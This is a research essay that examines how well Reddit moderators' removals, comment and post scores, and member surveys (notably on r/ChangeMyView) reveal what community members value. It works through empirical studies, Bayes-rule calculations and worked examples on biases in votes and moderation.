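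Norms that nobody breaks, which Chandrasekharan and colleagues call passive norms, are missing from the results as well. Successful enforcement can hide a norm in the same way. In *Who, Why, and How*, Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026) compared users' activity before and after 11.8 million removal explanations from 2021 to 2025. Users who received the explanation from a bot were the most likely to keep posting without an unusual number of further removals. Those who received it from an account representing the whole moderator team were the most likely to post much less. Bots may handle easier cases, so the source of the explanation may not have caused this difference. Either way, when users learn the rule or post less, they leave fewer violations from which a researcher could detect it.

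### Violations that stay up

Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, found that moderators removed very few of the comments that broke a norm, so a comment's survival does not even show that it was acceptable to them. The researchers looked for violations of the eight macro norms in 97 of the original 100 subreddits, over the same months of 2016–17 and again in the last three weeks of December 2020.

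The researchers trained a new classifier for each of the 97 subreddits and flagged any surviving comment that at least 80 of the classifiers would remove. They chose this threshold to miss as few violations as possible, knowing that most flagged comments would be harmless. Three crowd workers who had passed a training test then judged each comment in a sample of those flagged. The researchers also checked comments below the threshold and found that about 1% were violations. They combined the two rates by repeatedly resampling the data to estimate the rate among all surviving comments, with a range of uncertainty.

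About 6.3% of surviving comments in 2016–17 violated a macro norm, compared with about 4.3% in December 2020. Moderators removed 4.86% of all violations in the first period and 10.54% in the second. Removal rates varied widely by type of violation. In 2016–17, moderators removed 35% of comments with pornographic links and 26% of those that abused or criticised moderators, but only about 4% of misogynistic or vulgar comments and of inflammatory political claims. Bots can easily recognise links, which may explain part of the difference.

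Survival therefore says very little about whether a comment met these norms. By Bayes' rule, learning that a comment survived multiplies the odds that it was acceptable by

$$\frac{P(\text{survives} \mid \text{acceptable})}{P(\text{survives} \mid \text{violation})} \le \frac{1}{1 - 0.0486} \approx 1.05$$

The inequality holds because an acceptable comment survives at most 100% of the time. With the 2020 removal rate, the limit is about 1.12. Survival is better evidence that a comment is acceptable where moderators are stricter. In 2020 they removed 45% of pornographic links, so the limit for those links is about 1.8.

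The surviving violations may not all be mistakes. Moderators of a political forum could read an inflammatory comment and decide to leave it up, which would show that they tolerate it. Park, Seering and Bernstein accept that some subreddits permit what the macro norms forbid. But when they excluded political and sexual forums, 5.3% of surviving comments in 2016–17 were violations. Subreddits with more moderators per comment also had fewer violations, after allowing for their topics. This suggests that many violations survive because no moderator has read them.

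Members scored surviving violations lower than comments in general, but still positively on average. Their average score was 7.3 in 2016–17, compared with 10.3 for comments in general, and 6.1 in 2020, compared with 12.2. A developer who assumed that the community welcomed every surviving comment with a positive score would include many personal attacks, the most common violation in both periods.

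The estimates also imply that most removals were for something other than breaking a macro norm. If 16 million violations stayed up in 2016–17 and moderators removed 4.86% of the total, they removed about 0.8 million, less than a third of the 2.8 million removed comments in the original dataset. Local rules, filters and thread-wide removals would account for much of the rest, along with comments that broke a norm only in the context of their conversation, which the crowd workers did not see.

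### Removals with a stated reason

When a moderator names the rule that a comment broke, researchers don't have to guess from the text why it was removed. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations*, built a dataset called NormVio from such cases. They searched moderators' recent comments in the 100,000 most popular subreddits for replies that cited a rule by number or repeated its exact wording. They then recovered the removed comments from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit. The dataset has about 20,000 conversations that ended in a removal and 32,000 similar ones that did not, from 3,200 subreddits.

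The rules that subreddits write differ from the ones their moderators cite. The table gives both as percentages, which add up to more than 100 because a rule can belong to several types.

| Type of rule | Share of written rules | Share of cited violations |
|---|---|---|
| Incivility | 14 | 51 |
| Harassment | 6 | 14 |
| Spam | 26 | 12 |
| Format | 26 | 7 |
| Content, such as low quality or spoilers | 18 | 7 |
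| Off-topic | 12 | 7 |
| Hate speech | 3 | 4 |
| Trolling | 3 | 4 |
| Voting, etiquette and moderation itself | 5 | 3 |

Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues conclude that most rules are not enforced in practice, but some rules may have gone uncited because nobody broke them or because moderators enforced them without explaining. The researchers could not recover about 21,000 removed comments, slightly more than they found. If the archive mainly missed spam and badly formatted comments that bots removed within seconds, incivility would look more common than it was. The rules cited in NormVio show which standard a moderator applied to a comment, but they are a poor guide to how often moderators apply each standard.

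Written rules do not always help predict removals. Kim and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether a subreddit's moderators would remove a comment. Its average F1 was 0.70 when it was given the subreddit's name and 0.68 with the subreddit's rules. The rules helped in some forums with unusual standards. In r/Games, F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.70, still well below the 0.85 of a classifier trained on that forum's removals. The comments were from 2016 and 2017, and some of the rules may have changed before the researchers collected them.

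A subreddit's name can greatly help a model trained on removals to detect rule violations. Park, Mendelsohn and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise each type of violation, with and without the name in front of the comment. Adding the name raised the number of violations the harassment classifier found from 39 to 144, out of 205 in the test set, and reduced the number of other comments it wrongly flagged from 171 to 43.

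Many of the corrected mistakes involved comments that moderators had removed for incivility. In one, a member of r/classicwow, a forum for an old version of the game World of Warcraft, had called another user a stupid idiot. Without the subreddit's name, the model reasonably labelled the comment as harassment. But r/classicwow had no separate rule on harassment, and its moderators cited their civility rule for such comments. The researchers think the name helped because the model had learned which rules each subreddit had. A model could make this correction without learning how the members of r/classicwow feel about insults.

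## What members' votes show

Votes seem to record member taste more directly than removals do. Moderators decide what to remove, but any registered user can vote, easily and usually privately. Members therefore have little to gain by upvoting comments they find dull. Upvotes also work the same way in every subreddit, as Goyal, Lambert and colleagues note in *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (2026), which makes communities easier to compare. If jokes do well in r/funny and explanations do well in r/science, this suggests that the members of each subreddit like what they upvote.

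Comment scores show what a subreddit's members like only if the voters are members and vote on what they like. Earlier votes must also not influence them, and the score must depend on what a comment says, not on how many people saw it. Each of these assumptions fails to some extent.

### Traits of highly upvoted comments

Goyal and colleagues began with the 100 subreddits from the 2018 study of removals and kept the 80 that had enough suitable comments. They sampled 200 comments from each subreddit, 100 from 2016 or early 2017 and 100 from 2022, for a total of 16,000. Every comment scored above the 95th percentile for its subreddit and was a reply to another comment. The researchers excluded comments that moderators had written or removed.

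The researchers gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o each comment, the comment it replied to, and a description of the subreddit. They told the model that the comment had received many upvotes and asked for up to three keywords for traits that might explain the upvotes. The model could answer "N/A" if users should have downvoted the comment instead. The researchers then grouped similar keywords, first with a clustering program and then by hand. This left 64 values for 2016 and 72 for 2022, including "N/A" in each year.

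Only humour, relatability and, in 2016, conciseness appeared in at least three-quarters of the subreddits. GPT-4o found humour in 42% of the 16,000 comments and relatability in 48%. Empathy, nostalgia and creativity were less widespread, and many traits appeared in only a few subreddits. Two people checked 160 of the comments and judged that 77% of the traits GPT-4o had listed were present. The study calls these traits "values", although upvotes are better evidence of tastes than of values.

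Even as evidence of taste, the list lacks a comparison. A trait may be common in highly upvoted comments only because it is common everywhere. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{high score} \mid \text{joke})}{P(\text{high score})} = \frac{P(\text{joke} \mid \text{high score})}{P(\text{joke})}$$

If 42% of all replies were humorous, this ratio would be 1, and a joke would be no more likely than any other reply to score highly. If only 21% were humorous, a joke would be twice as likely as the average reply to score highly. GPT-4o labelled no low-scoring comments, so the study does not show which percentage is closer to the truth.

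The researchers compared high- and low-scoring comments only on prosociality, and the result suggests that the problem is serious. They measured prosociality by combining older classifiers' ratings of how supportive, agreeable and polite each comment was. GPT-4o had found prosociality among the top comments of 56 subreddits in 2016 and 49 in 2022. But among the subreddits where the classifiers' measure had a statistically significant relationship with votes, more prosocial comments were less likely to score highly in 76% in 2016 and 82% in 2022. Part of the discrepancy may come from the methods, since the classifiers gave a high rating to only about 46% of the comments that GPT-4o had labelled prosocial.

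### Upvoted traits and removed ones

Several traits appear both among highly upvoted comments and among the norm violations that Chandrasekharan and colleagues inferred from removals.

| Trait | Where removals suggested a norm against it | Where it appeared in highly upvoted comments |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes | A cluster of 22 subreddits, including r/AskHistorians and r/science | All 80 subreddits in 2016, and all but r/legaladvice in 2022 |
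| Personal stories | Mostly gaming subreddits, r/nosleep and r/askscience | Between 20 and 60 subreddits in 2022, but not r/science or r/legaladvice |
| Thanks and politeness | Two clusters with 21 subreddits, r/AskReddit and r/askscience | 56 subreddits in 2016 and 49 in 2022 |
| Personal attacks and offensive language | Nearly all subreddits | At least 83 of the 16,000 comments |

Members and moderators may not disagree even about jokes, the clearest apparent conflict between them. The jokes that members upvoted are ones that moderators had left up, possibly because they were good.

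GPT-4o found conciseness in the top comments on r/AskHistorians in 2016, which seems to conflict with the subreddit's rule on in-depth answers. This is probably because the sample contains only replies to other comments and leaves out answers posted directly beneath a question.

Both r/science and r/legaladvice have written rules against anecdotes, and personal stories are missing as a trait from the results for both. Goyal and colleagues take this as a sign that a community's guidelines affect its values. But moderators may have removed the anecdotes before anyone could sample them.

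The 83 attacks and offensive comments come from the 135 cases in which GPT-4o answered "N/A". Voters had put all 83 in the top 5% for their subreddits, so some people evidently enjoyed them.

### Predicted approval along a scale

A keyword such as "formal" doesn't say how much formality members want. Park, Li and colleagues (2024) built *VALUESCOPE* to estimate this. It adapts the return potential model, a method from 1960s social science that plots how strongly a group approves of a behaviour against how far the behaviour goes. They applied it to 13 subreddits about gender, politics, science or finance, and to six dimensions: politeness, supportiveness, sarcasm, humour, formality and verbosity. For formality, the procedure has five steps:

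1. **Rate the comments.** The language model GPT-4 decides which of two comments is more formal, for 1,250 pairs in each topic. The researchers train a smaller model on those decisions, and a comment's rating is the share of comparisons with other comments that it wins.
2. **Rewrite them.** Another language model, Llama 3, writes five versions of each comment, from very casual to very formal, and tries to keep the content the same. Automatic filters discard about a third of the rewrites.
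3. **Predict their scores.** A separate model for each subreddit learns to predict a comment's score from its text, the title of the post and the time. Given two real comments, these models pick the higher-scoring one about 74% of the time.
4. **Compare each rewrite with its original.** In the researchers' example, changing "ty!" to "thank you" raises the formality rating from 0.2 to 0.4 and the predicted score from 2 to 5.
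5. **Plot the average.** The horizontal axis shows the change in formality and the vertical axis shows the average change in predicted score.

For the $N$ rewrites that change formality by about the same amount, the height of the curve is

$$\hat{\psi} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[\Psi(a'_j) - \Psi(a_j)\big]$$

where $a_j$ is an original comment, $a'_j$ is its rewrite, and $\Psi$ is the predicted score. Subtracting the original's score removes the influence of its subject and its timing, because both versions share them. The peak of the curve marks the style that should earn the most approval.

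The researchers compared r/askscience with its parody, r/shittyaskscience, on a scale from toxic to supportive. In the science subreddits, predicted approval was negative for toxic rewrites and rose gradually as the rewrites became more supportive. The preference for supportive comments was stronger in r/askscience, so making the same answer kinder should gain more votes there than in the parody.

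Park, Li and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the rules, noting that r/askscience's guidelines discourage offensive language and encourage helpful answers. They explain the subreddit's preference for serious comments in a similar way, since it bans memes and jokes. If the rules do shape the curves, the curves cannot measure members' tastes separately from the rules.

The toxic end of the curve is also the least certain. If moderators of r/askscience had removed most toxic comments, the model that predicts scores would have had few to learn from. No one voted on the rewrites, and some were awkwardly worded, which could partly explain a low predicted score. People familiar with the topics judged 71% of the rewrites suitable for posting, compared with 91% of the originals.

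### What raises a post's score

In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025) tried to isolate the effect of wording on votes. They studied 11 million posts, not comments, from 100 subreddits between May and September 2020. A post counted as highly upvoted if its score was in the top quarter for its subreddit that month. They grouped posts whose authors had similar records of activity, past scores and removals, then compared highly upvoted posts with lower-scoring ones from the same subreddit and day.

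The researchers report odds ratios for a one-standard-deviation difference in each feature. Posts that invited broad discussion had 43% higher odds of a high score than narrow requests for help, and more readable posts had 40% higher odds. Asking more questions lowered the odds by 29%, toxicity by 5%, and tentative words such as "maybe" by 3%. The researchers describe these effects as causal, assuming that no unmeasured factor influenced both the wording and the votes. An attached picture could be such a factor, because they analysed only text.

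A low score does not necessarily mean that members disliked a question, since they can answer it without upvoting it. The person who asked may also care much more about the answer than the score. The researchers warn that voters may favour entertaining posts over informative ones.

The researchers also read the rules of five subreddits, including r/worldnews and r/DnD. Most of the rules restricted what people could post or covered civility and formatting. None recommended comparisons, numbers or talk of the future, all of which slightly raised scores in the study. The researchers call this a "policy-practice gap". The gap is some evidence that votes reflect more than written rules, although reading the rules would not reveal unwritten norms that moderators enforced.

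The wording of a post predicted its score only moderately well. Given a highly upvoted post and a lower-scoring one, a single model for all 100 subreddits ranked them correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Separate models for each subreddit averaged about 73%. Better models would predict more from the text, but scores also depend on things outside it.

### Who votes, and on what

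Reddit scores probably come from a small part of the audience. Few studies can observe voters directly, but for *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) recruited 309 Reddit users to install a browser extension that logged their activity on the site for a year. About half of them voted in fewer than 1% of their interactions. The participants were volunteers, so the exact share may differ for other users.

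A comment's score can misrepresent what most readers think of it if people with strong feelings vote more often. Suppose 1,000 people read a comment, and 400 enjoy it a lot while 600 find it slightly annoying. If 5% of the first group upvote it and 1% of the second downvote it, it gets 20 upvotes and 6 downvotes. Its score is 14, although most readers would rather not have seen it.

Participants voted on 41,540 posts, and for 73% of these they opened neither the content nor the comments before voting. These votes may show what people thought of the headline. This should be less of a problem for comments, whose text is usually visible next to the voting buttons. Participants cast several times as many votes on comments as on posts.

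Some voters are also outsiders. Reddit's r/all page, which shows posts from across the site to people who don't subscribe to those subreddits, accounted for 4.8% of participants' page loads. Someone who finds a thread there can vote in it without knowing the subreddit's customs. Park, Li and colleagues mention that political subreddits have rules against "brigading", in which outsiders arrive together to sway a vote. The logs do not show what share of any subreddit's votes came from non-members. That share is probably highest for popular posts, which reach the widest audience and supply many of the high scores that researchers study.

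### Earlier votes and visibility

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested whether people's votes are independent of earlier votes. They randomly altered the ratings of comments on an undisclosed news site and watched how later users voted. MIT News reported that the site resembled Reddit and that the experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months. Adding a positive vote made later positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. When the researchers added a negative vote, other users tended to correct it.

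In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016), Glenski and Weninger tested how a single vote affects scores on Reddit. From September 2013 to January 2014, their program randomly gave about 93,000 posts and 96,000 comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. They recorded the scores four days later and subtracted their own vote. An upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average but had no clear effect on comments. A downvote lowered post scores by 5% and comment scores by 37%.

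The difference may come from how the sites display comments. The site in the 2013 experiment put recent comments first, whereas Reddit ranks comments by their votes. At the time, Reddit showed only the top 200 comments in a thread by default, so one early downvote could push a comment out of view in a long thread. The averages also depend heavily on a few very high scores, since most comments in the Reddit experiment received no votes from other users.

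Position affects posts as well. In the browser logs, users were about four times as likely to interact with the post at the top of a page as with the tenth. If $n$ people see a comment, a share $v$ of them vote, and a share $p$ of those votes are upvotes, the score should be about

$$s = n\,v\,(2p - 1)$$

Suppose 2% of viewers vote. A comment that 10,000 people see, with 60% upvotes, gets a net score of 40. One that 1,000 people see, with 90% upvotes, gets 16. A preference pair based on these scores would label the first as preferred, although the people who saw the second liked it far more. Comparing comments posted at nearly the same time would reduce this error, but an early vote could still cause more people to see one than the other.

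### Scores compared with independent preferences

Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) tested how much votes still reveal about taste despite all this. In their online game, *GuessTheKarma*, players saw two images from the same subreddit and said which they preferred. The game hid the scores until they had answered. It collected 20,674 judgements of 400 pairs from eight subreddits, about 50 per pair.

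In 68% of the pairs, most players preferred the image with the higher Reddit score. When one image was in the top 5% for its subreddit and the other in the bottom half, the figure was nearly 90%, although there were few such pairs. Score differences among images in the top quarter were a poor guide to players' preferences. A large gap in scores is therefore reasonable evidence of a preference, at least for images, but a developer who turned every small gap into a preference pair would mislabel many pairs.

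Many of the players came from a forum about web games, and they were not a sample of each subreddit's members. Their tastes may differ from those of the original voters, which would make the scores look less accurate than they are. The players also guessed which image had scored higher, and active members of a subreddit and people who never used Reddit were each right about 63% of the time. This suggests that outsiders' votes on photographs of animals or landscapes may resemble members' votes. Their votes on answers to historical questions could differ, because an outsider may not recognise a poor answer.

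### Downvotes as rule enforcement

Members may downvote a comment that breaks a rule even if they enjoy it, and Reddit's customs encourage this. Glenski and Weninger describe downvoting as discouraged unless a post is spam, off-topic or otherwise improper. Upvotes can serve a similar purpose, and Goyal and colleagues cite research in which moderators used them to enforce certain values.

Downvotes can also change behaviour as a sanction would. A study described in the University of Michigan's *Tuning the tension* tracked Reddit users' comments and the scores they received. According to PsyPost, users tended to moderate their language after the score of one of their intensely worded comments fell below zero. This doesn't show why others downvoted the comments. The voters might have been upholding a standard of civility or disagreeing with the opinion.

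Surviving comments that broke macro norms still had positive scores on average, so if members use downvotes to enforce rules, they do so unevenly. The penalty for toxicity in *The Language of Approval* was also small. Neither result shows whether members were enforcing rules or expressing dislike, since they may both dislike an insult and think it breaks a rule. Downvotes on rule-breaking comments that members enjoy would be better evidence of enforcement.

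A minority of voters who enforce a rule can reverse a score. Suppose 70% of the people who vote on an anecdote enjoy it. With no rule against anecdotes, 100 votes would give it 70 upvotes and 30 downvotes, for a score of 40. Suppose instead that the subreddit bans anecdotes, and 30% of voters downvote any violation, whether or not they enjoyed it. If the other 70 voters still vote by taste, they cast 49 upvotes and 21 downvotes. The 30 who enforce the rule add 30 downvotes, which brings the score to −2. A model trained on that score would learn to avoid anecdotes in this subreddit, even if moderators never removed one and most voters liked them.

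## Whether members endorse what moderators enforce

Removals would be good evidence of member values if members endorsed what their moderators enforce. An argument that they do has three premises:

1. Members join a subreddit and stay in it by choice.
2. They support its rules.
3. Its moderators apply those rules as members would.

If all of this is true, moderators are enforcing rules that members endorse and also hold as values. Where nobody has asked members what they think, their freedom to leave is the main reason to believe that they support the rules and the way moderators apply them.

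Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, asked members whether they agreed with the subreddit's moderation. People on r/ChangeMyView post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. The study found high agreement with the rules as written (policy support) but much lower agreement with how moderators apply them to particular comments (practice support).

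### The freedom to leave

The legal scholar James Grimmelmann argued in 2015 that sites with many separately moderated communities let users "agree to disagree" about moderation. In Koshy and colleagues' summary of the argument, people join the communities that match their preferences. Someone who resents one history forum's ban on jokes can join another that allows them. If enough people do this, each subreddit ends up with members who accept its rules without having voted on them.

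Reddit users who dislike how a community is run can sometimes easily try another on a similar topic. *Improving Online Community Governance at Web Scale* (Weld, 2025) compares two such communities, r/cycling, with 1.4 million members, and r/bicycling, with 1.2 million. Only r/cycling bans surveys. All of its rules are prohibitions, while r/bicycling's focus more on what people should do. r/cycling has one moderator and r/bicycling has 13.

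But people can only sort themselves into communities by rules they know about. When Koshy and colleagues showed members of r/ChangeMyView its five rules mixed with five from other subreddits, members picked each real rule 82% of the time on average and each decoy 30%. Only 13% classified all ten correctly. The participants had recently commented there, so someone deciding whether to join would probably know less.

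Enforcement is even harder to see. Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, surveyed 907 people within hours of one of their posts being removed. Reddit did not notify them automatically, and 42% learned of the removal from the survey invitation, so until then they could not have left in protest over it. Other members would have had even less chance of noticing the removals.

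Leaving also has a cost. Let $u$ be what a member gets from a subreddit apart from a particular rule, $v$ what the best alternative offers, and $c$ how much the rule bothers the member. The member stays if $u - c > v$, which is the same as

$$c < u - v$$

For a member who endorses the rule, $c$ is zero or negative. If a member stays, we can infer only that $c$ is smaller than the advantage this subreddit has over the next best one. That advantage may be close to zero between r/cycling and r/bicycling, so a cyclist who stays in one probably doesn't mind its rules much. Someone who wants answers from the experts on r/AskHistorians may have nowhere comparable to go, so they might stay despite a rule they strongly dislike.

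The survey of people whose posts were removed suggests that many stay despite their objections. Jhaver and colleagues found that 43% of respondents thought they were likely to post in the same subreddit again, but only 24% agreed that the removal was fair. At least 19% therefore expected to keep posting without agreeing that the removal was fair. Some may have changed their minds later, and having just lost a post may have affected their answers.

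### Support for the rules as written

Koshy and colleagues needed private moderation records to compare members' opinions with moderators' decisions. They approached the moderators of 20 large subreddits with distinctive rules, and only those of r/ChangeMyView agreed to everything the study required. These moderators already published detailed guidelines and gave public reasons for most removals. Moderators who are less open, or less confident of their members' support, may be more likely to refuse such a study, so members and moderators could agree more on r/ChangeMyView than on the average subreddit.

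In March and April 2022, the researchers sent survey links to 8,376 people who had commented in the subreddit, and 798 completed the survey. Respondents rated their support for each rule from 1 to 5.

| Rule | What it requires | Mean support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct replies to a post must challenge some part of the poster's view or ask a clarifying question | 4.5 |
| 2 | No rudeness or hostility | 4.1 |
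| 3 | No accusing others of arguing in bad faith | 3.5 |
| 4 | Give a "delta", the subreddit's award for changing someone's view, when it is due and not otherwise | 4.5 |
| 5 | Comments must contribute something meaningful, so a comment that is only a joke, a link or an expression of agreement is not allowed | 4.1 |

For every rule except Rule 3, more than 70% of members gave a rating of 4 or 5. Rule 5, which bars comments that are only jokes, is especially relevant to the difference between tastes and values. Most members of r/ChangeMyView support it, although humour was among the traits of highly upvoted comments in nearly every subreddit that Goyal and colleagues studied. The rule allows humour within a more substantial comment, so members can support it without giving up jokes.

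Moderators sometimes enforce a standard because members do not already share it, as with Rule 3. After seeing the results, one moderator told the researchers that the rule "was adopted precisely because so many users disagreed" that accusing someone of bad faith was rude in itself. Even so, average support for the rule was above the midpoint of the scale. Some members may have come to agree with it, or they may have cared less about the principle than about the arguments such accusations start.

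The people who answered the survey had posted a median of 4 comments in the subreddit in the previous month, compared with 9 for everyone who received a link, and fewer of their comments had been removed. Koshy and colleagues corrected for this by estimating how answers varied with activity, past removals and account age, then reweighting them to match everyone invited. The results hardly changed. The correction assumes that people with similar histories would have answered alike whether or not they took the survey. It would fail if, for example, people who trusted the moderators were more willing to take part in a study the moderators had approved.

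No comparable survey of rules covers many subreddits, but Weld, Zhang and Althoff (2022) asked about broader values in *What Makes Online Communities ‘Better’?* Their 2,769 participants belonged to 2,151 subreddits and rated nine qualities, including safety, variety, trustworthiness and democracy, meaning community input into moderators' decisions. Participants said whether their subreddit should have less democracy (−1), the same amount (0) or more (+1).

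The change in democracy that moderators wanted averaged 0.15, compared with 0.35 for other members of the same subreddits. The study describes this relative difference as moderators wanting their communities to be 56.7% less democratic. Both averages are positive, so moderators as a group also wanted slightly more democracy, although more than twice as many moderators as other members wanted less. Moderators also thought their communities were less democratic than other members did.

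Members wanted slightly more influence over moderators' decisions, which suggests they were not fully satisfied with how moderators made them. But across subreddits, democracy was among the values people ranked lowest, and members may have wanted a say without objecting to any particular rule.

Members also disagreed among themselves, especially about safety, which the survey defined as the absence of offensive or harassing behaviour. They were fairly united in wanting more of it. But within subreddits, they disagreed 47% more about how safe the subreddit was than about its other qualities, and 13% more about how important safety was, even though most of the norms that Chandrasekharan and colleagues found across Reddit concern abuse. A single average for what members value can therefore hide a minority with very different experiences of the same forum.

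In *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025) studied what people say publicly about their moderators. They collected 67,545 rules from 5,225 communities between 2018 and 2023, along with 3.8 million posts and comments about how those communities were run. In an average community, 11% of these remarks were positive, 32% negative and 57% neutral. Satisfied members have less reason to mention moderators, so the figures do not show that unhappy members outnumber happy ones three to one.

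Communities with rules about formatting, tagging or advertising had more positive discussion of moderators than similar communities without them. Rules about what posts may contain, which would include bans on jokes or anecdotes, were associated with both more praise and more criticism. About 90% of communities have such content rules, so those without them are an unusual comparison group. The comparisons adjust for size and topic, but moderators who write careful formatting rules may also be better at other parts of moderating.

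Leibmann and colleagues also found that after moderators added a rule, the positive share of remarks about moderators rose by an average of 0.61 percentage points and the negative share fell by 0.77. After about six months, neither was clearly different from the year before the change. They suggest that members were partly responding to seeing moderators adapt to the community's needs. If so, the brief improvement is easier to explain as gratitude for a response to some recent problem, which people then forgot, and is not evidence that members held the new rule as a value.

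### Agreement with particular removals

Before showing members the rules, Koshy and colleagues asked them to judge real comments. They had recorded 441,000 comments over three months in 2021, along with users' reports and moderators' decisions. For the survey, they mostly drew comments that someone had reported for breaking one of the five rules. Each member saw five comments, each with its post and any comment it replied to, and said what they would do as a moderator and what they thought the actual moderators would do. Two members judged each of the survey's 1,876 comments.

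Members wanted to remove fewer comments than moderators did under every rule except Rule 4, where moderators usually gave a warning first. The gap was largest for Rule 1, where moderators had removed 80% of the reported comments. Members predicted that moderators would remove 39%, and said they would remove slightly fewer themselves.

Members and moderators can share values even if they differ in strictness. Suppose they rank ten comments the same way from worst to best, but moderators remove the worst eight and members would remove only the worst four. They disagree about whether to remove four of the comments, but they share a view of what makes a comment bad. A model that learned the ranking from removals would have learned something members believe, although its threshold for removal would be stricter than members want.

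Koshy and colleagues could check this, because they also estimated the correlation between the chance that a member would support removing a comment and what moderators actually did. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two always moved together, and 0 that members' support was no guide to the decision. The estimates ranged from 0.15 for Rule 1 to 0.45 for Rule 4. If support for removal were spread evenly from 0% to 100% of members, and moderators removed exactly the 80% of comments with the most support, the correlation would be

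$$\sqrt{3 \times 0.8 \times 0.2} \approx 0.69$$

A difference in strictness alone would therefore not produce a correlation as low as 0.15. For Rule 1, members and moderators seem to disagree about both how many comments to remove and which comments are worse.

The survey may understate overall agreement because it sampled only reported comments. The person who wrote a reported comment presumably thought it acceptable, and at least one reader did not. If users reported 5% of a forum's comments, and members and moderators disagreed on 40% of those but agreed on all the rest, they would agree on 98% of all comments. This matters for judging how satisfied members are likely to be with the forum they see. It matters less for interpreting removals, because reported comments make up most of the moderators' daily work on r/ChangeMyView.

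Another reply is that moderators are inconsistent too. Before the main survey, 4 of the subreddit's 19 moderators judged 134 old comments, almost none of which they had handled before. Their answers differed from the original decisions 26% of the time, compared with 30% for members who later saw the same comments. On this evidence, much of the disagreement comes from uncertainty in applying the rules rather than a clash between members and moderators.

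But this set was small and deliberately mixed, and included comments nobody had reported. The gap must have been larger in the main survey, at least for Rule 1. If moderators removed 80% of those comments and members wanted to remove 36%, members disagreed with the moderators' decisions at least 43% of the time. On the shared comments, moderators disagreed with one another about half as often as members did, which suggests they had a more settled standard.

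Because members disagree with each other, it is hard even to state the premise that moderators apply rules "as members would". Across the survey, the two members who judged a comment gave opposite answers about 30% of the time. In the counts that Koshy and colleagues published for Rule 1, 36% of members' answers favoured removal. Both members favoured removing 32 of the 244 comments, or 13%, about the share expected if each had decided at random with a 36% chance of favouring removal. In this sample, knowing that one member wanted a comment removed gave no indication of what the other would say, though a larger sample might reveal some agreement.

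Rule 1 was nonetheless one of the two most popular rules. The researchers' example of a violation is a commenter who says they have nothing to disagree with and have felt the same way for a while. The comment is friendly and harmless, and a member who sees it by itself may find no reason to remove it. But a thread full of such comments would defeat the purpose of the forum, so members can want the rule and still see little wrong with a single violation. The same is true of jokes in a history subreddit.

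The last part of the survey fits this explanation. Members reread the same comments with the list of rules and marked which rules applied. They found violations much more often than they had wanted removals, at rates closer to the moderators'. They may have forgotten the rules the first time, or recognised a violation and thought it too minor to act on. However, their judgments correlated only slightly better with moderators' decisions, so seeing the rules mostly made members stricter without bringing them much closer to the moderators on individual comments.

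Some members may agree with the standard but object to the penalty. In 6% of answers about what they would do, members wrote in another action, occasionally a warning, a lock on replies or reduced visibility. The correlation was highest for Rule 4, where moderators usually warned people first. A removal label can't record partial agreement, because a member who would have warned the author and one who saw nothing wrong both count as opposing removal.

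Members' predictions of moderators' decisions matched the actual decisions only slightly better than their own preferences did. Their predictions and preferences had a correlation of 0.89, so members seem to have assumed that moderators would do roughly what they would do themselves. This weakens the evidence for policy support. A member who rates Rule 1 a 5 while believing that moderators remove 39% of reported comments may be endorsing a milder rule than the one moderators enforce. Koshy and colleagues suggest that such mistaken assumptions are one reason the rules have stayed stable for years despite limited practice support. They did not test whether support would survive if members were told the real removal rates.

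Members of r/ChangeMyView appear to value the standards that the rules describe, but the moderators' individual decisions are a poor guide to how members would apply them. A model trained on removals learns from those decisions. It could learn that comments should challenge the poster's view, which most members endorse, but enforce this more strictly than most members would want.

Evidence from elsewhere on Reddit also points to limited practice support. In the survey by Jhaver and colleagues, 60% of people whose posts had been removed disagreed that the removal was fair. In written answers, 37% said they did not understand why their post was removed, and 18% accepted the removal as appropriate. These respondents are hardly neutral, but a few cited other members' reactions. One said that the removed post had almost 250 upvotes, with 99% of votes positive, and argued that everyone in the community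 had enjoyed it. If so, the removal is a clear case of a rule overriding members' tastes, though those members might still have supported the rule.

Users whose posts were removed were less likely to consider the removal fair if they said they had read the rules before posting, and more likely to if they found the rules clear. Some complained that moderators had removed posts that followed every guideline. Similarly, people on r/ChangeMyView accepted the rules but could not predict how moderators would apply them.

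*Perceptions of Moderators as a Large-Scale Measure of Online Community Governance* reports that communities where moderators remove more content generally discuss moderators more negatively, but that the opposite is true in news communities. Readers of news forums may want strict moderation because they have more to lose from unreliable posts. A community with many disruptive users would have both more removals and more complaints, so the general pattern does not show that removals cause resentment. It is still a reason not to assume that strict enforcement means members want strict rules, except perhaps in news communities.

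### Members who leave

On r/ChangeMyView, members who had more comments removed by moderators supported all five rules less than otherwise similar members, and those who commented more often supported them more. If people with many removals tend to leave, support among those who remain will rise even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 700 of a subreddit's 1,000 members support a rule, and enforcement drives out a tenth of the rule's supporters and half of its opponents. That leaves 630 supporters and 150 opponents, raising support from 70% to 81%.

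Under Grimmelmann's argument, this would count as sorting, and it is sorting in the sense that the remaining members hold the standard. But moderators selected those members by enforcing it, so their agreement cannot show that the rule expressed the community's values when moderators introduced it. Whether the people who left should count depends on whether a developer wants to serve the subreddit's current members or everyone who would like to take part. Koshy and colleagues surveyed only people who still commented, and they note that this could make agreement with moderators look higher than it is.

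It is less clear how many people leave because of removals. About 34% of the people Jhaver and colleagues surveyed thought it unlikely that they would post in the subreddit again. Those who had spent longer writing their post were less likely to think the removal fair or to plan to post again. If they acted on this, subreddits would lose some of the people who put the most effort into contributing, as well as careless and hostile posters. People who had expected the removal were more willing to return, and some of them were self-described trolls who posted to provoke a reaction.

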